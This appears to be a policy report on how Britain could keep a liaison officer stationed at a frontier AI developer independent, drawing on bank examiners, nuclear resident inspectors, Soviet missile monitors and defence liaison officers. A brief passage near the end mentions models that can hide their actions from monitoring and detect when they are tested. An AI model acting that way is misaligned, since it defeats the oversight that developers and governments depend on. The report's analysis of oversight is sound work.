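The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks in March 2018, some of them based in the banks' offices. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that regulators such as the OCC had often failed to make sure large banks managed their risks. Some analysts blamed regulatory capture, though GAO treats weak supervision as only one of many causes of the crisis.

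The best-known dispute concerns the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Carmen Segarra, an examiner who worked there for about seven months, secretly recorded some 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014. These appeared to show examiners who had doubts about a Goldman Sachs deal but were reluctant to press the bank. Segarra said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a federal court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was true. The recordings came from one side of the dispute, but they are rare direct evidence of how examiners talk among themselves.

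In 2013 a team of regulators from Australia, Canada and Singapore, led by the former OCC official Jonathan Fiechter, reviewed the OCC at its request. The team recommended moving examiners out of the largest banks, particularly those who had been there more than five years, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. It worried that resident examiners might get too close to a bank's managers and miss problems that several banks had in common. Examiners who shared an office could compare what they saw at different banks. Fiechter acknowledged that some of them would then have to fly to their banks regularly.

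The OCC had planned for years to move hundreds of big-bank examiners off site. Joseph Otting, a former banker, took over the agency in late 2017 and cancelled the plan in his second week. He called it "not practical", according to American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site*. The agency cited Manhattan rents and the time examiners would spend travelling, according to National Mortgage News' *New OCC head scraps plan to move big-bank examiners off-site*. Otting also argued that other reforms, such as rotating examiners, already dealt with capture. Senate Democrats, including Sherrod Brown and Elizabeth Warren, said the decision would make examiners more likely to sympathise with bankers, according to BloombergQuint's *Trump Watchdog's Reversal on Bank Oversight Ripped by Democrats*. Neither side seems to have had data on whether resident examiners were more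 lenient.

The rotation rules also had a gap. The OCC moved the head of each large bank's team to another bank every five years. The leaders of smaller teams had to change positions every ten years, but a new position at the same bank counted, so one of them could spend ten years on a bank's credit risk and another ten on its asset management.

GAO also found weak record-keeping at the OCC. Examiners did not have to record the internal discussions behind important decisions, and they had to delete drafts of key documents. If someone had softened a finding, a later reviewer might have found no trace of the change. The OCC at first disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations, but GAO now lists seven as implemented. For example, examiners must now explain why a proposed finding did not reach the final letter to the bank. Britain could copy this rule at almost no cost by keeping every draft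 of the officer's reports and asking why a warning was removed.

### Do examiners go easy on future employers?

Between 2015 and 2017, 610 OCC employees left for reasons other than retirement, and 86 departing employees told the agency they were going to a bank or similar company. Of those 86, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or because bank officials had contacted them. A senior examiner who was responsible for a bank for at least two months of their last year may not accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving. If an examiner accepts a job at a bank they examined, the OCC is supposed to review their past work for signs of favouritism.

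Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used publicly available CVs to trace moves between regulators and the private sector. More people both joined and left regulators when enforcement was intense, although far fewer left than joined. If examiners earned bank jobs by being lenient, one would expect more of them to leave when enforcement was light. The researchers think the pattern fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation better than an exchange of favours. Under this explanation, banks hire examiners for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when regulators enforce them strictly.

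This is somewhat reassuring, but a pattern across states cannot show whether a particular examiner dropped a finding. The liaison officer also has no rules to enforce. A developer would hire the officer for knowing how officials in London think and which of them to call, and the officer could learn that whether their reports were mild or tough.

The same study found that regulators were struggling to keep staff. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 percent of people who started working in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. The best-educated left soonest. In a 2015 summary for Liberty Street Economics, the researchers explained that many examiners moved to the private sector when the economy was booming. They warn that restricting such moves could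 make it even harder to recruit good people.

### Inspectors who live near nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors watch maintenance and tests, respond to accidents and receive allegations from staff. The program began as a trial in 1974 (NRC, *Resident Inspector Program*). The commission assumes it will keep at least two residents at every operating reactor (Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026), which means more than a hundred inspectors across the country's 54 nuclear power plants.

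Until 2025, resident inspectors had to leave a plant after seven years. Hanson (2025) pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the limit forced inspectors to move and made the jobs hard to fill. The commission then raised the limit to ten years because of "continued difficulty" in finding staff (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). It also told managers to let inspectors work remotely for up to three years at the end of a tour, so they would not have to relocate unnecessarily.

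The commission already pays extra to fill these posts. Its job advertisements on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, offer residents a retention payment of 15 percent of basic pay, and another advertisement there offers a one-time payment of up to 50 percent of pay for moving to some sites. If the commission has to pay this much to find engineers in an industry that has many of them, Britain should expect to pay a lot to rotate AI specialists.

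Inspectors at plants that make nuclear fuel must also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity", according to the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026). They normally cannot return to a plant they have left, even after working elsewhere. A new resident typically overlaps with the old one for about three months.

The commission also grades itself, and in 2025 it gave its worst rating, red, to its measure of "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", according to Aird (2026), *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*. Aird attributed the rating to the government shutdown late that year and expected it to recover in 2026. The measure's name suggests that it tracks experience at other sites, so even a green rating would not show that inspectors were objective. Seven resident offices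 had also fallen below 90 percent of their planned staff, although staffing was better than in previous years.

Resident officers can also lose inspection time. In March 2026 the commission adopted changes that reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent when combined with earlier cuts and others it had proposed, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The commission justified the March changes partly by the industry's improved safety record. Britain could make a similar mistake by posting an officer to San Francisco and counting that as oversight while giving the officer too much other consular work.

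### Few experts and fewer places to send them

Rotation and cooling-off periods are harder to apply in AI because few people understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's research director. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025.

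Governments cannot compete on pay. CAISI, now called CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million each, ten times CAISSI's annual budget. Meta disputed that such offers were common. A liaison officer is unlikely to be offered a bonus that large, but even an ordinary salary at an AI developer, plus shares, could be several times what a civil servant earns.

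Past employment can also end a government career abruptly. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, was CAISI's director for four days in April 2026 before the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising where Burns had worked. But the Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had decided to go in another direction. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director and that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. It had not done so by early November.

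The OCC has a more orderly rule for former bankers, who may not examine a former employer for two years after leaving it. If Britain adopted this rule, a researcher who had just left OpenAI could not be a British liaison officer there, and a competitor such as Anthropic might not want them either. The researcher might be most useful in London for those two years.

Rotation has a similar problem. The OCC can move an examiner among 20 large banks, but there are only a few frontier developers, and each would worry about what an officer had learned at the previous one. Britain would probably have to bring its officers home after one posting.

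### An officer too close to politicians at home

A home government can also compromise an officer's independence. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News, relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

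A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Cairncross's office asked developers in September to let American testers see new models before AISI did.

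None of this shows that anyone has changed a test result. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on models, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice if someone does. Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped. Britain should be more careful about relying on CAISI's findings in place of its own officer's.

Britain could misuse its officer too. During trade talks, the prime minister's office might ask the officer which of the developer's products were running late. An intelligence agency might ask which engineers were unhappy or short of money. If the developer discovered either request, it would probably cancel the officer's badge, and it might also turn away officers from other countries.

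The Vienna Convention lets Britain decide whom its officer answers to. In its agreement with the developer, Britain could promise that only AISI would give the officer assignments and that the officer would not recruit sources for an intelligence agency. The officer should be able to refuse requests from anyone else and should keep a record of those requests. The developer could not check any of this, and because AISI is part of a government department, ministers could still pressure it.

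Protecting the officer from the developer can make political pressure worse. An officer whose promotion depends entirely on the British government may hesitate to report news that ministers would rather not hear. Britain should therefore let the officer's original reports go to more than one department, so that no single minister's office can soften them without others noticing.

### Comparing the safeguards by cost

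The table lists the main safeguards from roughly the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Safeguard | Cost to Britain | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every draft and explain deleted warnings | Very little | Cannot catch what the officer never wrote down |
| Cooling-off period of a year | Little money, but fewer good applicants | Hard to enforce against someone who has left government |
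| Rotation every two or three years | A move, new approvals and lost contacts | A new officer starts with few sources |
| Analyst in London who checks the reports | One more salary | Sees only what the officer may send home |
| Second officer in San Francisco | A salary, housing and another set of approvals | Both may make the same friends |

A cooling-off period should also cover the developer's competitors, since they too would pay for what the officer has learned. But a ban that broad rules out most of the best jobs in the field, so few people would accept it without something in return. Britain could guarantee the officer a year of work on other subjects at AISI after the posting. It could also ask the developer to promise not to hire the officer during that year. California law restricts agreements that keep people out of jobs, so lawyers would need to check whether the promise was enforceable.

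Ten-year tours suit a nuclear plant better than an AI developer. A reactor changes slowly, so an inspector's technical knowledge stays useful for years. If a developer replaces its models every few months, the government loses less useful technical knowledge when an officer leaves after three years. The officer's contacts at the company still matter, and a three-month overlap like the nuclear inspectors' would let the old officer introduce the new one to them.

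The London analyst is probably the best value, because the analyst has no friends at the developer to protect. If Britain had officers at several developers, the analyst could also compare their reports, much as Fiechter's team wanted bank examiners to do. If test data could not leave the developer's San Francisco office, the analyst would have to visit occasionally to read it.

A second resident could notice when the first had become too trusting, but Britain may not need to pay for one. It should already have a deputy in case the developer removes the officer, and that deputy could be the analyst who checks the officer's reports from London. The deputy would visit the developer for a week every few months and take over at the end of the officer's tour. After a sudden removal, the deputy would need a day to fly in. A deputy who hoped to be welcome at the developer might also be too lenient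 with it, so someone at AISI with no prospect of the posting should also read the reports.

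## Foreign officials stationed at private plants: missile monitors and defence liaison officers

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for the government that regulates the company they watch, but a British officer in San Francisco would not. Foreign officials with protected status have rarely lived beside a private company's plant, though Soviet missile monitors did so in Utah from 1988. Other governments also post liaison officers to American defence contractors. Those officers have less legal protection than the monitors had, but their work is closer to what Britain would want.

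### A Soviet outpost in Utah

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. The plant was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. The United States wanted its own people at the gate to make sure no SS-20 left in an SS-25's canister.

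No American factory made anything comparable, but the United States opened one to monitoring for the sake of reciprocity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history. The site was Plant Number 1 at Magna, near Salt Lake City, where Hercules, a private company, had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until June 1987.

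The treaty let each country keep up to 30 monitors at the other's plant for 13 years. If no such missiles came off an assembly line for 12 months after the second year, both countries would lose the right to monitor. The first teams arrived in July 1988, and monitoring continued until 2001, with Russia taking over from the Soviet Union.

### Approving and removing the monitors

Each government had to send the other a list of up to 200 proposed monitors no later than one day after the treaty took effect. Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the host had 20 days to reject anyone it found unacceptable, and anyone it did not reject was approved. The host then had to issue visas valid for at least two years. Monitors had to be citizens of the country that sent them.

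With up to 200 names for 30 places, either side could replace a monitor quickly. Britain's pre-approved deputy would serve the same purpose on a smaller scale.

Once a monitor was approved, the host could require their removal only if it determined that they had broken the inspection rules, committed a crime on its territory or been expelled before. The sending state then had to take the monitor off the list and out of the country immediately. This power was much narrower than the one in Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, which requires no grounds. But the host decided for itself whether the grounds applied, so a false accusation would still have worked, though it would have removed only one of the other side's 30 monitors.

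### Immunity without diplomatic status

The annex on privileges in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* borrowed directly from the Vienna Convention. Monitors had a diplomat's protection from arrest under Article 29 and immunity from the courts under Article 31. Their papers, homes and offices had the protection that Article 30 gives a diplomat's papers and residence. Immunity for official acts continued after they left. The annex says these protections were to help monitors do their work and "not for their personal benefit", the same functional reasoning as in the Vienna Convention.

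Monitors did not have all the privileges of a diplomat. Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, described Soviet inspectors as "not diplomats, and they are certainly not tourists" (Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*). Customs officers searched their luggage. The host also examined their equipment on arrival and impounded anything unconnected with the inspections.

Two governments that deeply distrusted each other accepted this combination. It is a precedent for letting the developer inspect the officer's laptop before any files go on it.

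The monitors' offices stood outside the plant's fence, so their legal protection did not close off any part of the plant itself. A small protected office across the street from the developer might suit Britain better than a desk inside with uncertain legal status. It would also save the officer a trip to the consulate to write each report, though the State Department would have to approve the office.

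Most of the protected Americans at Votkinsk were not government employees. Up to 23 of the 30 worked for Hughes Technical Services, which won a $1.8 million contract to run the monitoring equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They had immunity because their names were on the approved list. Two governments willing to write a treaty could therefore give similar protection to an evaluator from a group such as METR.

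### What the monitors could see

Monitors could walk along the plant's fence and watch its exits, but they could not go inside. The plant could have at most three exits, and anything big enough to hold a banned missile, or its longest stage, had to leave through the main gate.

At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. The Americans declared which ones were large enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet monitors then checked the cargo with a measuring tape and a fixed rod. At first they looked for anything more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. A later agreement reduced the length to 3.25 metres.

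Votkinsk was harder to monitor because the permitted missile looked much like the banned one. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The Americans could have a canister opened eight times a year to look inside, and they had the right to X-ray the railcars that carried missiles.

Each team wrote a monthly report that listed the large vehicles leaving the plant and any measurements taken. The host could add written comments, but the protocol gave it no right to edit the report. A developer worried about misleading reports could reasonably ask Britain for the right to comment on factual points. To do so, it would have to see part of each report, and Britain should allow this only when the subject is not the developer's own honesty.

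The protocol barred monitors from disclosing what they learned without their own government's permission, so Moscow could share it with anyone it liked. Hercules relied on the fence to protect its secrets. A developer with an officer inside the building would need an agreement that, unlike the monitors' protocol, names who may read the information and limits how it is shared further.

### Living beside the plant

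Both governments let the monitors travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, but only for leisure and with their escorts' permission. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse at Votkinsk, wrote in a letter that 30 people lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask 24 hours ahead if they wanted to leave, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviets often refused, and when they agreed, an escort went too.

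The Soviet monitors in Utah spoke at service clubs and went to sports events, but could not visit private homes. Lajoie had about as many American escorts at Magna as there were Soviets. The Soviet team changed leaders roughly every two months, although several came back for further tours.

These rules must have made it hard for monitors to grow too close to the people they watched. The monitors worked with tape measures and did not need anyone at Hercules to trust them. A liaison officer's best information might come from an unplanned lunch, so the same rules would ruin the officer's work.

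### What Hercules had to do, and who paid

The treaty bound the US government, which had to secure the company's cooperation separately. An American detachment worked with Hercules to put a double fence, two miles long and nine feet high, around the 185-acre site, and the government built a new road to the main gate. All the plant's employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and security. The protocol required the escorts to include representatives of the plant.

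A week before the monitors arrived, Lajoie praised Hercules for its "cooperation" after what the agency's history calls a difficult start.

Washington might have had trouble forcing the company to accept much more. Koplow argued in *Arms Control Inspection* (1988) that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, would allow many kinds of treaty inspection, require a warrant for others, and prohibit some. Chemical weapons inspections now require a warrant if the owner refuses. Monitors who stayed outside the fence probably raised fewer problems than inspectors who wanted to search company files.

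The side that sent monitors paid for their food, transport and housing, and for utilities and building work at their post. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US government built a $1.6 million apartment complex for the Soviet team in West Jordan, Utah, and the Soviets paid for it. Britain could likewise cover the developer's costs for a desk, security checks and staff time.

These rules do not cover a company's lost working hours or leaked secrets. It is hard to find out whether the US government paid Hercules for either, so the case offers little help with the hardest part of a developer's contract, compensation for a leak.

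Some contractors did more than the treaty required. General Dynamics served charcoal-broiled swordfish to Soviet inspectors on short visits to its Convair plant but declined a request for vodka, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*. Roos, who had planned for the visits, believed this hospitality had set the tone for inspections in both countries.

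### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

The most serious quarrel was over the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk. The Americans had installed it by January 1990, about 18 months after their first monitors arrived. Soviet officials then raised concerns about radiation safety, operating procedures and storage of the magnetic tapes.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to X-ray it, but the Soviets had not yet accepted that the X-ray machine was ready. Both sides agreed to leave the railcar in a building in the American compound, where monitors watched it constantly.

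On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking the missile away. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, and had the canister opened so that monitors could look inside. Two more missiles left that day without an X-ray.

James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts sent by the two governments spent five days at Votkinsk working on the problem and agreed to technical changes. The machine was running by the end of the month.

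The monitors had two advantages that a British officer would lack. When the Soviets blocked one method of checking, the treaty provided another, and a refusal at the factory gate became a dispute between foreign ministers within days. Even so, the Votkinsk dispute took most of a month to settle, and a developer that planned to release a model in three weeks could hold out until the release.

Britain should therefore ask for a second way to check anything important. For example, if the developer withholds a test result, the officer could have a right to question the people who ran the test.

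### Did the monitoring work?

Under the treaty, the United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet side 1,846, according to International Information Programs. Other inspectors verified that destruction, so the monitors at Magna and Votkinsk should not get the credit for it.

Their own results are harder to judge. According to the agency's history, the monitoring developed much as the negotiators had intended, apart from the X-ray dispute. The Los Angeles Times (1989) concluded after a year that inspectors could follow the agreed procedures without infringing on the host's security. The two countries also used continuous monitoring in START, their 1991 treaty on long-range missiles, so both presumably found it tolerable.

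Lajoie acknowledged that smuggling SS-20s out of the one Soviet site with 30 resident Americans might not be the most likely way to cheat. He hoped the post would become "a rather sleepy night watchman's activity". An uneventful post could mean that the monitors deterred cheating, nobody wanted to cheat, or any cheating happened elsewhere.

The last possibility is a bigger worry with AI. Moving a missile assembly line takes years and leaves traces that satellites can detect, but an AI developer could move a sensitive project in an afternoon to another office or to a team the officer never meets.

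### Liaison officers at American defence contractors

The US Defense Department hosts many foreign liaison officers, soldiers or civil servants who represent their own governments in its dealings with allies. An officer's embassy requests the posting and vouches for the officer's security clearance, and the part of the department that will host the officer certifies them. The host also issues a delegation of disclosure authority letter, which sets out what information the liaison officer may receive, and appoints an American contact officer to supervise the arrangement.

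These officers' work sometimes takes them to private contractors. American industrial security rules allow long stays by foreign nationals at companies with classified contracts only when a contract or an agreement between governments requires them. The company can decline a visitor even if the US government has approved them. If it accepts, it generally needs a technology control plan explaining how it will keep the visitor away from export-controlled information that the approval does not cover.

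The visitor's badge identifies them as a foreign national, and they usually need an escort outside the areas they are allowed to use. The company normally keeps custody of classified papers. It may lend the visitor a safe, but it remains responsible for the contents, and its security officer can inspect them. The US government can make an exception for papers supplied by the visitor's own government. These protections are much weaker than those the Vienna Convention gives an embassy's files.

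Certification does not give the officer diplomatic immunity. An officer who is also accredited to an embassy has whatever immunity goes with that position. Other officers from NATO countries may be covered by the alliance's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement, which gives the sending state the first right to prosecute offences committed in the course of official duty but generally leaves other local crimes to the host.

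American agreements on liaison officers typically let the host withdraw an officer's certification at any time. The host must explain why it wants the officer removed, but the sending state cannot delay the departure by disputing the explanation. This rule would do little to protect an honest officer who had reported something embarrassing.

### Access and immunity in the two cases

| | Soviet monitors at Magna | Liaison officer at a US contractor | British officer at the developer |
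| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who consents | Both governments, by treaty | The US government and the contractor | The US government and the developer |
| Immunity | Most of a diplomat's | None from certification alone | For official acts, as a consular officer |
| Who can remove the officer | The US government, on listed grounds | The US government at any time; the contractor can close its site | The US government at any time; the developer can cancel the badge |
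| What the officer observes | Large objects leaving a gate | Approved information about a weapons programme | Research, test results and internal use of models |
| Why the company cooperates | Its government has signed a treaty and is a major customer | The officer's government is often a partner or customer | Goodwill, or pressure from a government |

The monitors had strong immunity but saw very little, while liaison officers can see a good deal and may have no immunity. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would arrest its people or steal its secrets, so they agreed to give the monitors strong immunity and limit what they could see, whereas allies worry less about both risks.

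Because Britain is an ally, the defence liaison officer is a better precedent for its posting than the missile monitor. The written disclosure letter is especially worth copying, because a company's engineers can learn from it what they may discuss before a foreigner asks. In return, Britain could offer to accept the badge and the escort rules for restricted areas. It should still insist on official-act immunity, because its officer may have to report things that embarrass the host company, whereas a defence liaison officer mostly reports on a programme that both governments want to succeed.

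If the United States and China ever exchanged officers, the missile treaty would be a more realistic starting point.

### Measuring missiles and understanding research

The missile monitors had a clear rule to check and an object that was easy to measure. At Votkinsk, much of the argument was about 20 centimetres in the length of a rocket stage. A new monitor could learn the procedure in weeks, and monitors who disagreed could measure again.

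A liaison officer cannot determine from any single measurement whether a model is dangerous. For the model that can hide its actions from the developer's monitoring, the officer would need to know how the company ran the test, whether the model could detect that it was being tested, and what happened when someone repeated the test. Two competent people could disagree about the same results, and the officer has no treaty limit to compare them with.

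Some parts of AI development are closer to missile production. A resident monitor at a data centre could count the advanced chips arriving and check how much electricity the building used. This would help if two governments agreed to limit the size of training runs. But the monitor could not tell what the chips were computing, and a developer might divide a run among several sites. A government that wants to know how a model behaves would learn much more from an officer working near the safety team.

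Defence liaison officers show that foreign officials can follow complicated technical work at a private company. But they usually cover a defined programme with a budget, specification and schedule. At an AI developer, the important question may concern a project that did not exist when the officer arrived, so any disclosure letter would need frequent revision, perhaps every few months. The officer should also be able to request additions between reviews.

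### Companies that depend on government customers

Hercules made rocket motors for the American military, a major customer, so it had good reason to help when asked. The monitors watched vehicles leaving Plant Number 1, which had already stopped the sensitive work of making the product banned by the treaty. Managers at Votkinsk, a state enterprise, had even less choice about cooperating.

The officer would be watching a developer's most valuable work while competitors raced to match it. Many of the developer's customers are private, and some might object to a foreign official in the building. The US government can pressure the developer through export controls, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but that would help only if the US government wanted the British officer there.

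In 1987 the United States did want something in return for letting Soviet officials live in Utah. Lajoie recalled that the American side had particularly insisted on resident monitors because it was worried about what might come out of the missile plant at Votkinsk. Britain has no equivalent plant to offer access to. Besides an exchange of officers, it could offer to share with CAISI what its officer learned about dangerous models, if the developer agreed.
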